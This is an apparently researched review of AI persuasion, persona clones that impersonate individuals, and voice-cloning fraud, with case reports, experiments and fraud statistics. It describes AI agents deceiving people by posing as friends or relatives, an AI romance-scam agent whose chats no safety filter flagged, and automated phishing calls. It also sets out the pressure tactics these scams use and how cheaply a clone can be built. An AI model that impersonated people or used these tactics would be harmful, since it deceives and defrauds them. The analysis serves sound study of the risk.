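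Sounding like an expert may persuade people more than sounding familiar. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) links part of the models' advantage over human persuaders to complex language, which may suggest expertise. A chatbot that copied a plain-spoken user would lose that part of the advantage.

Studies of chatbots that don't imitate anyone also show that a chatbot can persuade people who don't especially like or trust it. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbot's personality as a whole had no effect on donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot designed to shift people's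 moral judgements succeeded, even though participants found it no more likeable or convincing than a control chatbot.

In an older experiment, *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023) had 401 people listen to a voice assistant that gave misinformation about COVID-19. Some heard an assistant whose personality was similar to their own. According to a university news article, NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants then said they would get vaccinated. This included half of those with a matched assistant, which works out at 25 of about 50, compared with 16 of the other 58.

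The researchers had expected a matched assistant to make misinformation more believable. They suggest that people listened more carefully to an assistant like themselves and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. The group was small, and co-author S. Shyam Sundar says researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

Adapting a message's content to the reader, rather than its style, has had mixed results. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which political adverts that AI systems adapted to the reader's personality were slightly more persuasive than untailored ones. Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could backfire. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city's flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant that gave everyone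 the same arguments against the experts. For some participants, it explained these with examples from their job or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

The plain assistant changed participants' confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them worked no better than using neither. The tailored assistant told participants that it was drawing on their background, so a subtler approach might have worked better. But most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it whichever assistant they talked to, so the assistant didn't need to resemble people to talk them out of following expert advice.

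## Copying a particular person's writing and character

A persona clone, unlike a chatbot that imitates its user, has to pass for someone else, perhaps to people who have known that person for years. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) divides what others recognise in a person into six parts: the ability to produce language, character (including values and style), memory, awareness of the present situation, the way experience changes the person, and events that have lasting consequences for them.

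Brunet expects a clone with fluent language and the right style to convince a stranger in a short chat. Friends will also test its memory, and a spouse may eventually notice that its experiences don't change it. The paper contains no experiments, but other researchers have measured how well language models copy some of these traits.

### Writing style

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether language models can imitate how 400 ordinary people write in news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another of their texts, and had to write that text in their style. Software trained on these people's real texts then guessed who had written the result.

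The software ranked the right author among its top five guesses for about 60% of imitated emails, compared with 80% of real ones. For blogs, the figures were 40% and 96%. Some of the imitations' success comes from subject matter, which the software uses as a clue because people tend to write about the same subjects. Models that saw only the summary and no samples still scored 28% on emails and 18% on blogs. For news articles, adding samples raised the score only from 86% to 90%. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference for any kind of text.

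Newer models did poorly on a different test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave three Amazon reviews by one person to six models from around January 2026 and asked for a review of another kind of product in that person's style. They used a network that does for writing what a voiceprint network does for speech, and measured the distance between two texts as one minus their cosine similarity. Real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if it was less than about 0.26 from the samples.

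Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded no more than 3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Across the 100 authors, its reviews repeated around 700 sentences from the samples word for word, while two sets of real reviews by the same authors had only 58 sentences in common. Copied sentences might still fool a reader who hasn't seen the originals. Gupta and Ishihara chose people with a very consistent style, which was easier for the models to imitate, so the success rates for most writers may be lower. Stronger models released since then might do better.

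More elaborate methods may also work better. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), text that GPT-4o wrote from simple prompts failed to get past software that checks whether two texts have the same author. But Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which more sophisticated attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitations with a small open model. Judges ranked the volunteer's real answers and the imitations by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, often ranked an imitation above the real answer. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than they did any imitation.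 The experiment had only one volunteer and 12 judges, but it shows why a test with strangers can make a clone look better than it is.

Guo and colleagues also found that training the model further on the messages helped it reproduce the volunteer's brevity and casual phrasing. Searching the archive for relevant messages and adding them to the prompt helped more with reproducing opinions and preferences. Combining the two methods worked best.

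### Opinions and choices

Park, Zou and colleagues made the best-known attempt to copy people's opinions in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. They then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The model and the person answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and their answers matched on 68.85% of the questions.

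People don't always agree with themselves, either. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25% of their answers. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have been choosing between two options almost at random. Even a perfect copy couldn't predict that reliably, so the researchers used the person's own consistency as the standard:

normalised accuracy = the model's agreement with the person / the person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

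This gives 68.85/81.25, or about 0.85. A model can get many answers right without knowing anything about the person, so this score does not mean that it captured 85% of them. In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a rewritten version of the paper that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The new version reports that always guessing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, which would give a normalised accuracy of 0.75.

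| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from guessing to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracies. By the stricter measure in the last column, a two-hour interview gets the model halfway. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed 80% of each transcript. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the model seems to rely on what people said rather than how they said it.

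The models were worse at predicting what people do. Participants also played five games for money, including a trust game. None of the prompted models predicted a person's choices better than the average choice of all participants did, and adding the interview didn't help. The models' choices tended to earn more money than people's real choices.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites less encouraging results from Peng and colleagues. Across 19 preregistered studies, copies based on more than 500 survey answers per person had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own responses, modestly better than a model given no information about the person. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in copies based on demographic details, which agreed with a generic copy 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Copies based on an interview and survey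 answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic copy 64% of the time. So detailed information helps, at least with attitudes, but a copy can be right about what most people think and still miss what is unusual about the person it imitates.

Talking like someone doesn't necessarily help a model judge like them. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), AI copies of two people talked, and researchers compared how much the copies liked each other with how much the real people had. Training a copy on its owner's speech did not make it better at predicting whom the owner would like.

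### Whether a familiar voice brings the personality with it

A cloned voice might make up for some of these gaps if hearing it led listeners to fill in the rest of the person. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, tested this with an animated character. Participants first rated the personality of someone they knew, from memory. They then rated the character twice, once when it spoke with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. For each trait, the researchers calculated

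distance = |rating of the person − rating of the character|

If personality carries over with the voice, the distance should be smaller for the familiar voice.

In the first study, 17 students rated their lecturer. The lecturer's voice reduced the distance for likability from 2.56 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale, and for agreeableness from 1.74 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. It did not significantly change the distance for competence or the other four personality traits.

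The team preregistered the second study, which involved 65 followers of two social media personalities. This time the familiar voice had no significant effect on likability or agreeableness, and only the distance for extraversion fell, from 1.19 to 1.02. The voice also had no significant effect on trust. The researchers tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone would be about one in three. An earlier report on the same experiments, *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026), adds that smaller distances may partly reflect participants' uncertainty about how to rate the character.

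Many participants recognised the voice but noticed where it differed from the original, and they often complained about the character's stiff face. The clone reminded them of the voice's owner without making the character seem like that person. A better clone and better animation might have had more effect. Participants also knew they were watching an animated character, whereas a caller with a cloned voice claims to be the person, so the result is weak evidence about impersonation. It suggests, though, that a company can't give its virtual assistant a celebrity's charm just by copying the voice.

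### Deceiving people who know the person

Two teams have tested persona clones in live text chats with people who knew the person being imitated. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) imitated 12 people and recruited 114 of their acquaintances, friends and relatives. After a three-minute chat, participants said whether they had been talking to the person or to an AI system. The best imitation, a small open model trained on the person's messages and supplied with memories extracted from them, passed as the person 44% of the time. The best imitation that used only a prompt passed 25% of the time. Participants recognized the real person only 71% of the time.

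The memories raised the pass rate by about two percentage points, well within the margin of error. They seemed to help more when the topic was personal, such as a favourite holiday, but the model sometimes used them where they didn't belong. Participants who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, while even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person.

Questions about current events or the person's surroundings reliably exposed the models. Today's models can search the web, so asking about last night's match may no longer work. Asking what you and the person argued about at breakfast will probably still work, unless the model has a record of the argument.

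Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which the judge chats with two people at once and must identify the real friend. They first tried it without AI, in groups of three people who knew each other well. One person imitated a second while the third judged. The judge was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing, so recognising a friend from text alone is apparently difficult even when the impostor is human.

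The team then built a clone of the paper's lead author from 434,085 messages sent or received over a decade, a personality test and a short autobiography. The 20 judges were friends who had known him for an average of six and a half years. They chose the clone over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the clone in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the clone was more convincing than a human impostor or less convincing than the author.

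The judges commented that the clone had picked up the author's style but exaggerated it, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. It also didn't argue back when a friend called it incompetent, which the friend found suspicious. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned a trip to New Orleans they had taken together. To deceive someone close to the person it imitates, then, a clone needs to use that person's habits in moderation, react as they would and bring up shared experiences at the right moment.

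The rules made impersonation easier by requiring the players to discuss imaginary emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and barring questions like what one had given the other for a birthday. But impersonation was also harder than in everyday life because the judges knew that one of the two players was an impostor. They did not know that it might be an AI system, and when the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected this.

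Neither team gave its clones a voice or tested them on people who had no reason to be suspicious. It is therefore unknown how often a clone with both the voice and manner of a close relative would deceive someone answering the phone.

### Copies made with and without permission

People who are about to lose their speech often want a convincing copy of their voice. Patients with progressive diseases such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis already record their voices in advance, but older methods usually required several hours of good audio. For *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) used a phone to record patients with tongue cancer before surgery at a hospital in Bengaluru. The recordings averaged 41 seconds, and the team cloned the voices on an ordinary computer with no internet connection.

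Eight of the 34 recordings weren't good enough to use. For the other 26 patients, the clone's voiceprint generally matched the recording about as closely as different parts of the recording matched each other. Patients and relatives rated the clones highest for identity and trust, and lower for naturalness and emotional acceptance. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the clones help patients communicate after surgery. Their questionnaire asked relatives whether they would believe it was the patient if they heard the clone on the phone. These families would welcome a clone that convincing, but a fraudster could use one to deceive people.

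Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that authorised copies of someone's writing and character could also be useful for drafting emails, attending routine meetings and, after the person dies, giving advice to their grandchildren. They would require human approval before a copy made a financial or legal commitment. Brunet proposes copies that exist only for a limited time and a particular task.

A person who agrees to have their writing copied may not have the consent of the people they write to. The lead author's archive included messages exchanged with 2,949 others, and he had sent only 39% of the messages. Shi and colleagues excluded messages from anyone who hadn't consented, but ordinary users may not be so careful. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected that the other people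 in those conversations aren't notified and can't opt out.

Someone could also make a copy without asking the person. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, training a model on 500 examples took less than five dollars' worth of computing and was enough to match the best prompted model. A former partner or colleague may already have that many messages from the person on their phone.

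## How impersonation is used in fraud and manipulation

In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that a man told her a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to leave the house at once. Over the next five hours, she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter didn't appear at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her, Del Mastro phoned the daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

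Del Mastro recognised the voice, so she had no doubt about who was in danger. The rest of the call served to stop her from checking. Calling her daughter would have ended the fraud, but she did so only after she had paid.

### Why doubt offers little protection

Someone in this position might pay even if they thought the call was probably a hoax. Let p be the listener's estimate of the chance that the emergency is real, M the money demanded, and H the harm of ignoring a real emergency, expressed in money. If paying would prevent the harm, it is better than refusing when

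p × H > M

In Del Mastro's case, the demand was for $5,400. If a daughter's life is valued at a million dollars, which is surely too low, then paying is better whenever the chance that the call is real is above 0.54%. A parent who is 99% sure that the call is fake should still pay, if paying and refusing are the only options. The fraud can therefore succeed even with a fairly poor voice clone.

The parent can usually hang up and phone the daughter instead. This is an easy way to find out whether the call is real, so the fraud fails unless the caller can prevent it. Urgency makes checking seem too slow, threats make it seem dangerous, and isolation removes anyone who might suggest it.

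An employee whose boss asks for a large transfer faces a different calculation. Refusing a genuine order might cause a delay and anger the boss, but that is a small harm compared with losing millions, so a careful employee should want to be nearly certain before paying. This suggests that the quality of the imitation matters more in company fraud than in a family emergency, although nobody has tested this.

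Hyun, the marketing researcher, told Arshad that people drop their defences when a voice is similar in timbre to that of someone they know, although her experiments didn't test such voices. A simpler explanation is that people trust a voice that sounds like their daughter's because it has nearly always been hers.

### Five kinds of trust cue

The best-known company case took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. A finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup received a message that he suspected was phishing, an attempt to trick him into giving up money or information. He set his doubts aside after a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and he paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

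*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a model of how fraudsters make a request believable. The table shows how the model's five kinds of trust cue apply to both frauds.

| Kind of cue | What the victim notices | Hong Kong video call | Del Mastro's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric | A familiar voice or face | The finance chief and colleagues | Her daughter's voice |
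| Institutional | Job titles, procedures, official language | An order from a senior executive | None reported |
| Contextual | Details that fit the victim's life or work | Internal project terms and good timing | The caller knew she had a daughter |
| Social proof | Other people who seem to accept the request | Several colleagues on the call | None; the caller asked if she was alone |
| Provenance | Signs that a message really comes from its supposed source | No specific example | None; the number was unknown |

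Ashraf treats authority, urgency, secrecy and fear separately, as triggers that push the victim to act on the cues. He calls the result "decision compression", meaning the victim has less time and fewer ways to confirm who is asking. In the Hong Kong case, the transaction was supposedly confidential, and interrupting a meeting of senior colleagues to ask for proof of identity would have seemed rude.

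Ashraf's model is conceptual and he has not tested it. He applied his coding scheme to only one fraud, the same one he uses to introduce the idea. He says all five kinds of cue were present in it, but his scheme has no entry for provenance cues. He calls voices and faces the most powerful kind because people are bad at detecting fakes. That doesn't follow, because a fake cue can be hard to detect and still have little influence on what people do. To rank the cues, researchers would have to vary them one at a time and count how many people complied.

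The model is still a useful reminder that a cloned voice is one cue among several. Del Mastro's caller needed little besides the voice and her fear, while the Hong Kong fraud combined the voices with colleagues, titles and office routine.

### Officials, executives and lawyers

Fraudsters can also impersonate officials to exploit their authority. In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail that sounded like Steve Moser from the local sheriff's office. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon as saying that the scammers had cloned the voice and also used Moser's picture. The article describes Moser as the sheriff, but the local news report it links to calls him a captain.

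The Florida voicemail was one of many scams in which callers claim that someone has missed jury duty or faces arrest. Cole mentions similar reports from Georgia and Pennsylvania, which say only that the callers sometimes sounded like local officers. A resident who has never spoken to the officer cannot compare the caller's voice with his from memory, so a clone may help the scammer only with people who have met the officer or who look up a recording of him.

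In the largest recent case, American prosecutors have charged Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with using AI to impersonate corporate executives and defraud companies of nearly $130 million, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Police arrested the three in Europe, and they are awaiting extradition. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog post about the Justice Department's announcement, says the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and also involved posing as lawyers from major firms. A request that seems to come from the boss carries authority, and a supposed lawyer can give a plausible reason to keep it secret.

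No court has ruled on these allegations. The prosecutors refer to the imitation of "voices or images" and do not name the tools, so the $130 million does not measure how much people can steal with voice cloning alone.

Cole also mentions a February 2026 fraud in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. Cole's article appeared before prosecutors announced the New York charges, and the methods are similar, so adding the two sums could count the same fraud twice.

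In three of these cases, the copy never had to hold a conversation. Del Mastro heard a short burst of crying before the man took over, the Florida resident got a voicemail, and, according to Ashraf, the Hong Kong fraudsters used prerecorded video. The persona clones that failed when friends asked about shared memories would have worked here, because nobody had a chance to ask. A fraudster who controls the conversation may not need live imitation, though it does exist, and Cole notes that her publication, 404 Media, investigated scams using it in 2025.

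### Two experiments with scam calls

News reports describe the frauds that worked. To learn how often people comply, and why, researchers have to stage the calls themselves.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a security workshop paper, comes closest to the real situation. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from the first person's number. Afterwards, the researchers looked for recurring themes in what both members said about the experience.

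They conclude that a familiar voice from a trusted number is highly persuasive and can get people to do what the scammer asks. Both the people who lent their voices and those who received the calls thought the trick would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a car accident or an arrest. They saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed in advance.

The experiment shows that such a call can work on people who know the speaker, which listening tests with strangers' voices cannot show. But only seven people received a call, one in each pair, which is too few to show how often such calls work. Even if all seven had complied, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 59%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

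It also can't show how much the voice contributed. The familiar voice and the trusted number always came together, and many people would believe a text message from their sister's number without hearing her. Testing a stranger's voice from the sister's number, and the sister's voice from an unknown number, would separate the two effects. Del Mastro's case suggests that the voice can be enough, since her caller's number was unknown.

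*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell a synthetic voice from a human one when both read a scam script. The team wrote four openings for scam calls, two meant to frighten (a compromised bank account and a problem with the tax office) and two that offered a prize. Two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and the team produced matching versions with two generic synthetic voices. The team then asked 22 Americans to label the 16 resulting clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, as AI-generated or human, or to say they were unsure.

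Participants labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues call this significantly worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" answer as a mistake and compared the result with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Their results for individual clips imply that participants chose "unsure" 11% to 21% of the time. Without those answers, participants were right 42% to 47% of the time, which is close to guessing and consistent with the team's finding that sensitivity (d') was about zero.

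The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI-generated" for five of the eight human clips. Participants often took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a real person, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so they couldn't help listeners tell the two apart. The human speakers were also reading aloud, which may have made them sound stiff. There were only two of them, both men, so the result could depend heavily on how well they read.

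Nine of the 22 participants had taken cybersecurity training. They averaged about 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. Nine people are too few to show that such training is useless for this task, but it didn't make them experts.

Defences that rely on spotting synthetic speech can fail even when people spot it. One participant was sure that a clip was AI-generated but assumed that the bank had generated it for customer service. Companies do use synthetic voices, so recognising one is no reason to think a call is fraudulent. It is just as easy to mistakenly trust a call because the voice is human, when the caller may be a fraudster.

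Bhatti's participants never had to decide whether to hand over information, and the voices weren't copies of anyone they knew. The experiment is about detection, whereas *You Creep! It Really Worked!* is about compliance. Neither measured how strongly people believed the caller, and the calculation above shows that someone can comply while believing very little of what the caller says.

### Scams without a copied person

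Fraudsters also use language models to write emails and chat messages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how a model can quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive. It also describes how a model can generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, work that once required a large staff.

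*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, an experiment Ashraf cites, measured how often people complied with a request in such conversations. Over a week of chatting, 46% of those who talked to an AI agent complied, compared with 18% of those who talked to human operators. Popular safety filters flagged none of the conversations. The agent made its request after days of friendly contact because, unlike a clone, it had to build trust from nothing.

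The result doesn't show that personal details made the difference, because an AI agent may simply answer faster, stay patient for longer or write more warmly than someone paid to run several chats at once. Tailoring backfired in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but personal details may work differently in a scam. A correct project name in an email suggests that the sender works for the company, even though it doesn't strengthen the argument for a payment.

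Bhatti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Figueiredo and colleagues fully automated phone calls by connecting a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line. In controlled tests, the system got sensitive information from a substantial share of the people it called. For voice cloning, the main point of this and the chat experiment is that a system can get people to comply without posing as anyone they know.

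### What the official figures count

The FBI started tracking AI as a separate category in its figures for 2025. That year it received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
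|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and appeals to affection | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

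In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay. Despite the name, it can include a phone call in a cloned voice. Fake family emergencies belong to the fourth row, and the FBI says victims reported losing more than $5 million to them. Of all the figures, this one is the most closely related to voice cloning, but the FBI doesn't say that all these calls used a clone. If each victim had lost as much as Del Mastro, $5 million would represent about 900 people in a country of more than 300 million.

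Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI. Some of these schemes use fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives to recommend an investment, while others use AI only to write messages. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI, so the total might also include losses from buying shares in a non-existent AI company. The losses therefore can't all be attributed to voice cloning, or even to deepfakes in general.

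PPC Land, a trade publication, concludes that the figures almost certainly understate AI's role because they include only complaints in which the victim mentions it. This is probably true of the total. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded. Such people are unlikely to notice that a language model wrote the messages.

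Victims' reports could undercount or overcount cloned voices. A victim who never doubted the voice may report a kidnapping threat without mentioning AI. Another may have heard a stranger crying on a bad line, learned about cloning from the news and concluded that the voice was a clone. Investigators could check only if someone had recorded the call and they had a reliable test for synthetic speech.

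The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. More than a million of these reports concerned imposters, who took over $3.5 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress in March 2026. About $920 million of this went to people posing as government officials, up from $866 million a year earlier, the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reports. The agency sorts these cases by whom the fraudster claimed to be, so the totals don't show how many involved voice cloning. Someone who claims to be from the tax office counts as an imposter whether they use a cloned voice, their own voice or a text message.

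Surveys can include victims who never file a report. Arshad cites one by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimates that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the losses reported to the FTC. Of the scams people described, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. That is well above the FBI's 2%, perhaps partly because surveyors can ask about AI directly. But the 12% figure depends on what victims noticed or suspected, and it doesn't separate voices from videos and text.

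Large cases make the totals even harder to interpret, because one group of fraudsters could steal more than thousands of fake kidnappers combined, and a single bank transfer might double an annual total. The nearly $130 million in the New York indictment is more than four times the business email losses in all the complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. The two figures don't conflict, because the alleged scheme covered several years and foreign companies may never have complained to the FBI.

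### How much cloning adds

A sceptic could accept all of these cases and still argue that victims comply mainly because of the script and the pressure. Telephone fraud flourished before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made simulated scam calls as an experiment. According to Bhatti and colleagues' summary, it showed that people often go along with such calls even when they say they are suspicious. If suspicious people comply anyway, a more convincing voice might not increase compliance much.

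The loss figures fit this view reasonably well. Investment fraud costs victims far more than any other kind, and it usually begins with a stranger. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* says that some of the costliest imposter scams began with a fake security alert, often apparently from a bank, which led victims to move their money to "protect" it. Few people know anyone at their bank by voice, so these scammers have no familiar voice to clone.

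The sceptic's argument is weaker for frauds that depend on imitating a particular person. The Hong Kong worker doubted the first written request, and by his account he dropped his doubts because he recognised his colleagues on the call. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that imitation added something, but it comes from one person who was explaining a very expensive mistake and had every reason to stress how convincing the fakes were. He also saw several faces, so the case is weak evidence of what a voice alone would have done.

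For family emergencies, the earlier calculation supports both sides. A parent needs only a small chance that the danger is real to justify paying, so a sobbing stranger on a bad line might be enough. But without a clone, many parents might notice that the voice was wrong and think the chance was close to zero. A clone could raise that chance from one in a thousand to one in twenty, which in Del Mastro's case would have been the difference between hanging up and paying. Nobody knows the real numbers, because no experiment has compared the same emergency call with and without the right voice.

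Cloning could also increase losses without making any single call more persuasive. The sceptic's argument concerns only the success rate, but total losses also depend on the number of attempts. If software lets one fraudster imitate a hundred families' relatives in a day, even a modest success rate would produce many victims.

Cloning probably adds little to frauds that any official-sounding stranger could carry out, and more to those in which the request makes sense only from one person and the victim knows how that person sounds. Frauds of the second kind seem to be a small part of reported fraud, but they include some of the largest individual losses.

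### Persuasion without a false identity

A seller, a political campaign or a voice assistant could subtly make its voice or writing style more like each user's own, without claiming to be anyone else. Nautilus gives the example of a company that takes samples of a customer's voice from voice-search or voice-command apps and uses them to personalise its adverts.

Matching an assistant's voice to the user's would not be technically difficult, since the assistant already receives enough of the user's speech to compute a voiceprint. Going by the experiments on self-similar voices, the company would probably benefit only slightly per customer, but the gains could add up. If 10% of a million customers accept an offer and a matched voice raises this to 11%, the company gains 10,000 sales. No individual customer could show that they accepted because of the voice.

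This makes the practice hard to discover. A victim of fraud eventually learns that the daughter was at work or that the money is gone, but a customer who bought a slightly worse insurance policy because the voice seemed pleasant may be quite satisfied. That customer has nothing to report, so the official figures would not include the case.

Nautilus describes the voice version as theoretical, and neither the magazine nor Hyun names a company that has tried it. Hyun thinks companies use some voice data to improve their service but says that "we don't really know what they're doing with our voices". The lack of a known example is therefore only weak evidence that nobody does it. Each customer hears only one version of the voice, so only a comparison between customers or a leak from inside the company would reveal the difference.

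Companies also have a reason not to use familiar voices. Hyun expects that customers might find such a voice creepy if they learned that a company was using it deliberately to persuade them. The risk to its reputation could deter a well-known brand, but it would matter much less to a firm that expects to deal with each customer only once.

Blevins found that ChatGPT already shifts its writing style slightly towards each user's. This looks like a by-product of how the model works, and there is no sign that OpenAI designed it to sell anything. A company that deliberately imitated its users' writing would be gambling on a technique with little evidence behind it.

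Fraudsters may have more to gain from sounding like their listeners than ordinary sellers do. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ray and colleagues in which accent and ethnicity affected how susceptible people were to voice phishing. A caller who claims to be from the victim's bank has no familiar voice to copy, but could choose a synthetic voice with the victim's accent. Hyun's results suggest that a shared accent would matter most when listeners have no other way to judge the caller, and fraudsters try to create that situation.

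## How to measure the effect of imitation

To find out how much imitation adds to trust, researchers have to change whom a voice resembles and keep everything else the same. The tests that developers commonly run on speech systems and chatbots don't do this.

### What existing tests measure

People who build cloning software mostly want to know whether the speech sounds natural and whether it sounds like the right person. In *Seeing Your Speech Style* (2024), which describes a system that picks a voice to suit a photograph of a face, eight listeners rated the output for both. The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between voiceprints and used speech recognition software to count wrong words. According to *Automatic Voice Identification after Speech Resynthesis using PPG* (2024), resemblance is usually measured with a similar mix of listeners' judgements and automatic scores.

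A perfect score on all of these would show that a clone is accurate, but not that people trust it more. The automatic scores are also less objective than they look. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a voiceprint depends on the network's design, the speech it was trained on and the scoring method, so it isn't a fixed property of someone's voice. A study that calls a voice "self-similar" because it scores above a threshold should name the network and check that people also hear the resemblance.

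Detection tests measure how well people or software can tell real voices from synthetic ones. The detector that Müller and Choong used for comparison stayed above 94.5% accuracy and did far better than their players. But a listener who spots a synthetic voice may still comply. Erscoi and Kinnunen's participants marked little of the fully synthetic speech as artificial, yet rated it clearly lower than real speech for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. The researchers suggest that an attacker could win compliance from people who feel that something is "off" but don't act on the feeling.

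Persuasion tests are more relevant, because they measure whether people change their minds or behave differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone gave a new rating and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

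On policies and investments, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, but its effect on behaviour was mixed. It made people more likely to sign a petition but not significantly more likely to donate, and it led more people to stake their bonus on an investment. With supplements, some beliefs changed but neither measure of behaviour did. An experiment that measures only beliefs can therefore mislead about what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that most earlier research on AI persuasion measured only attitudes.

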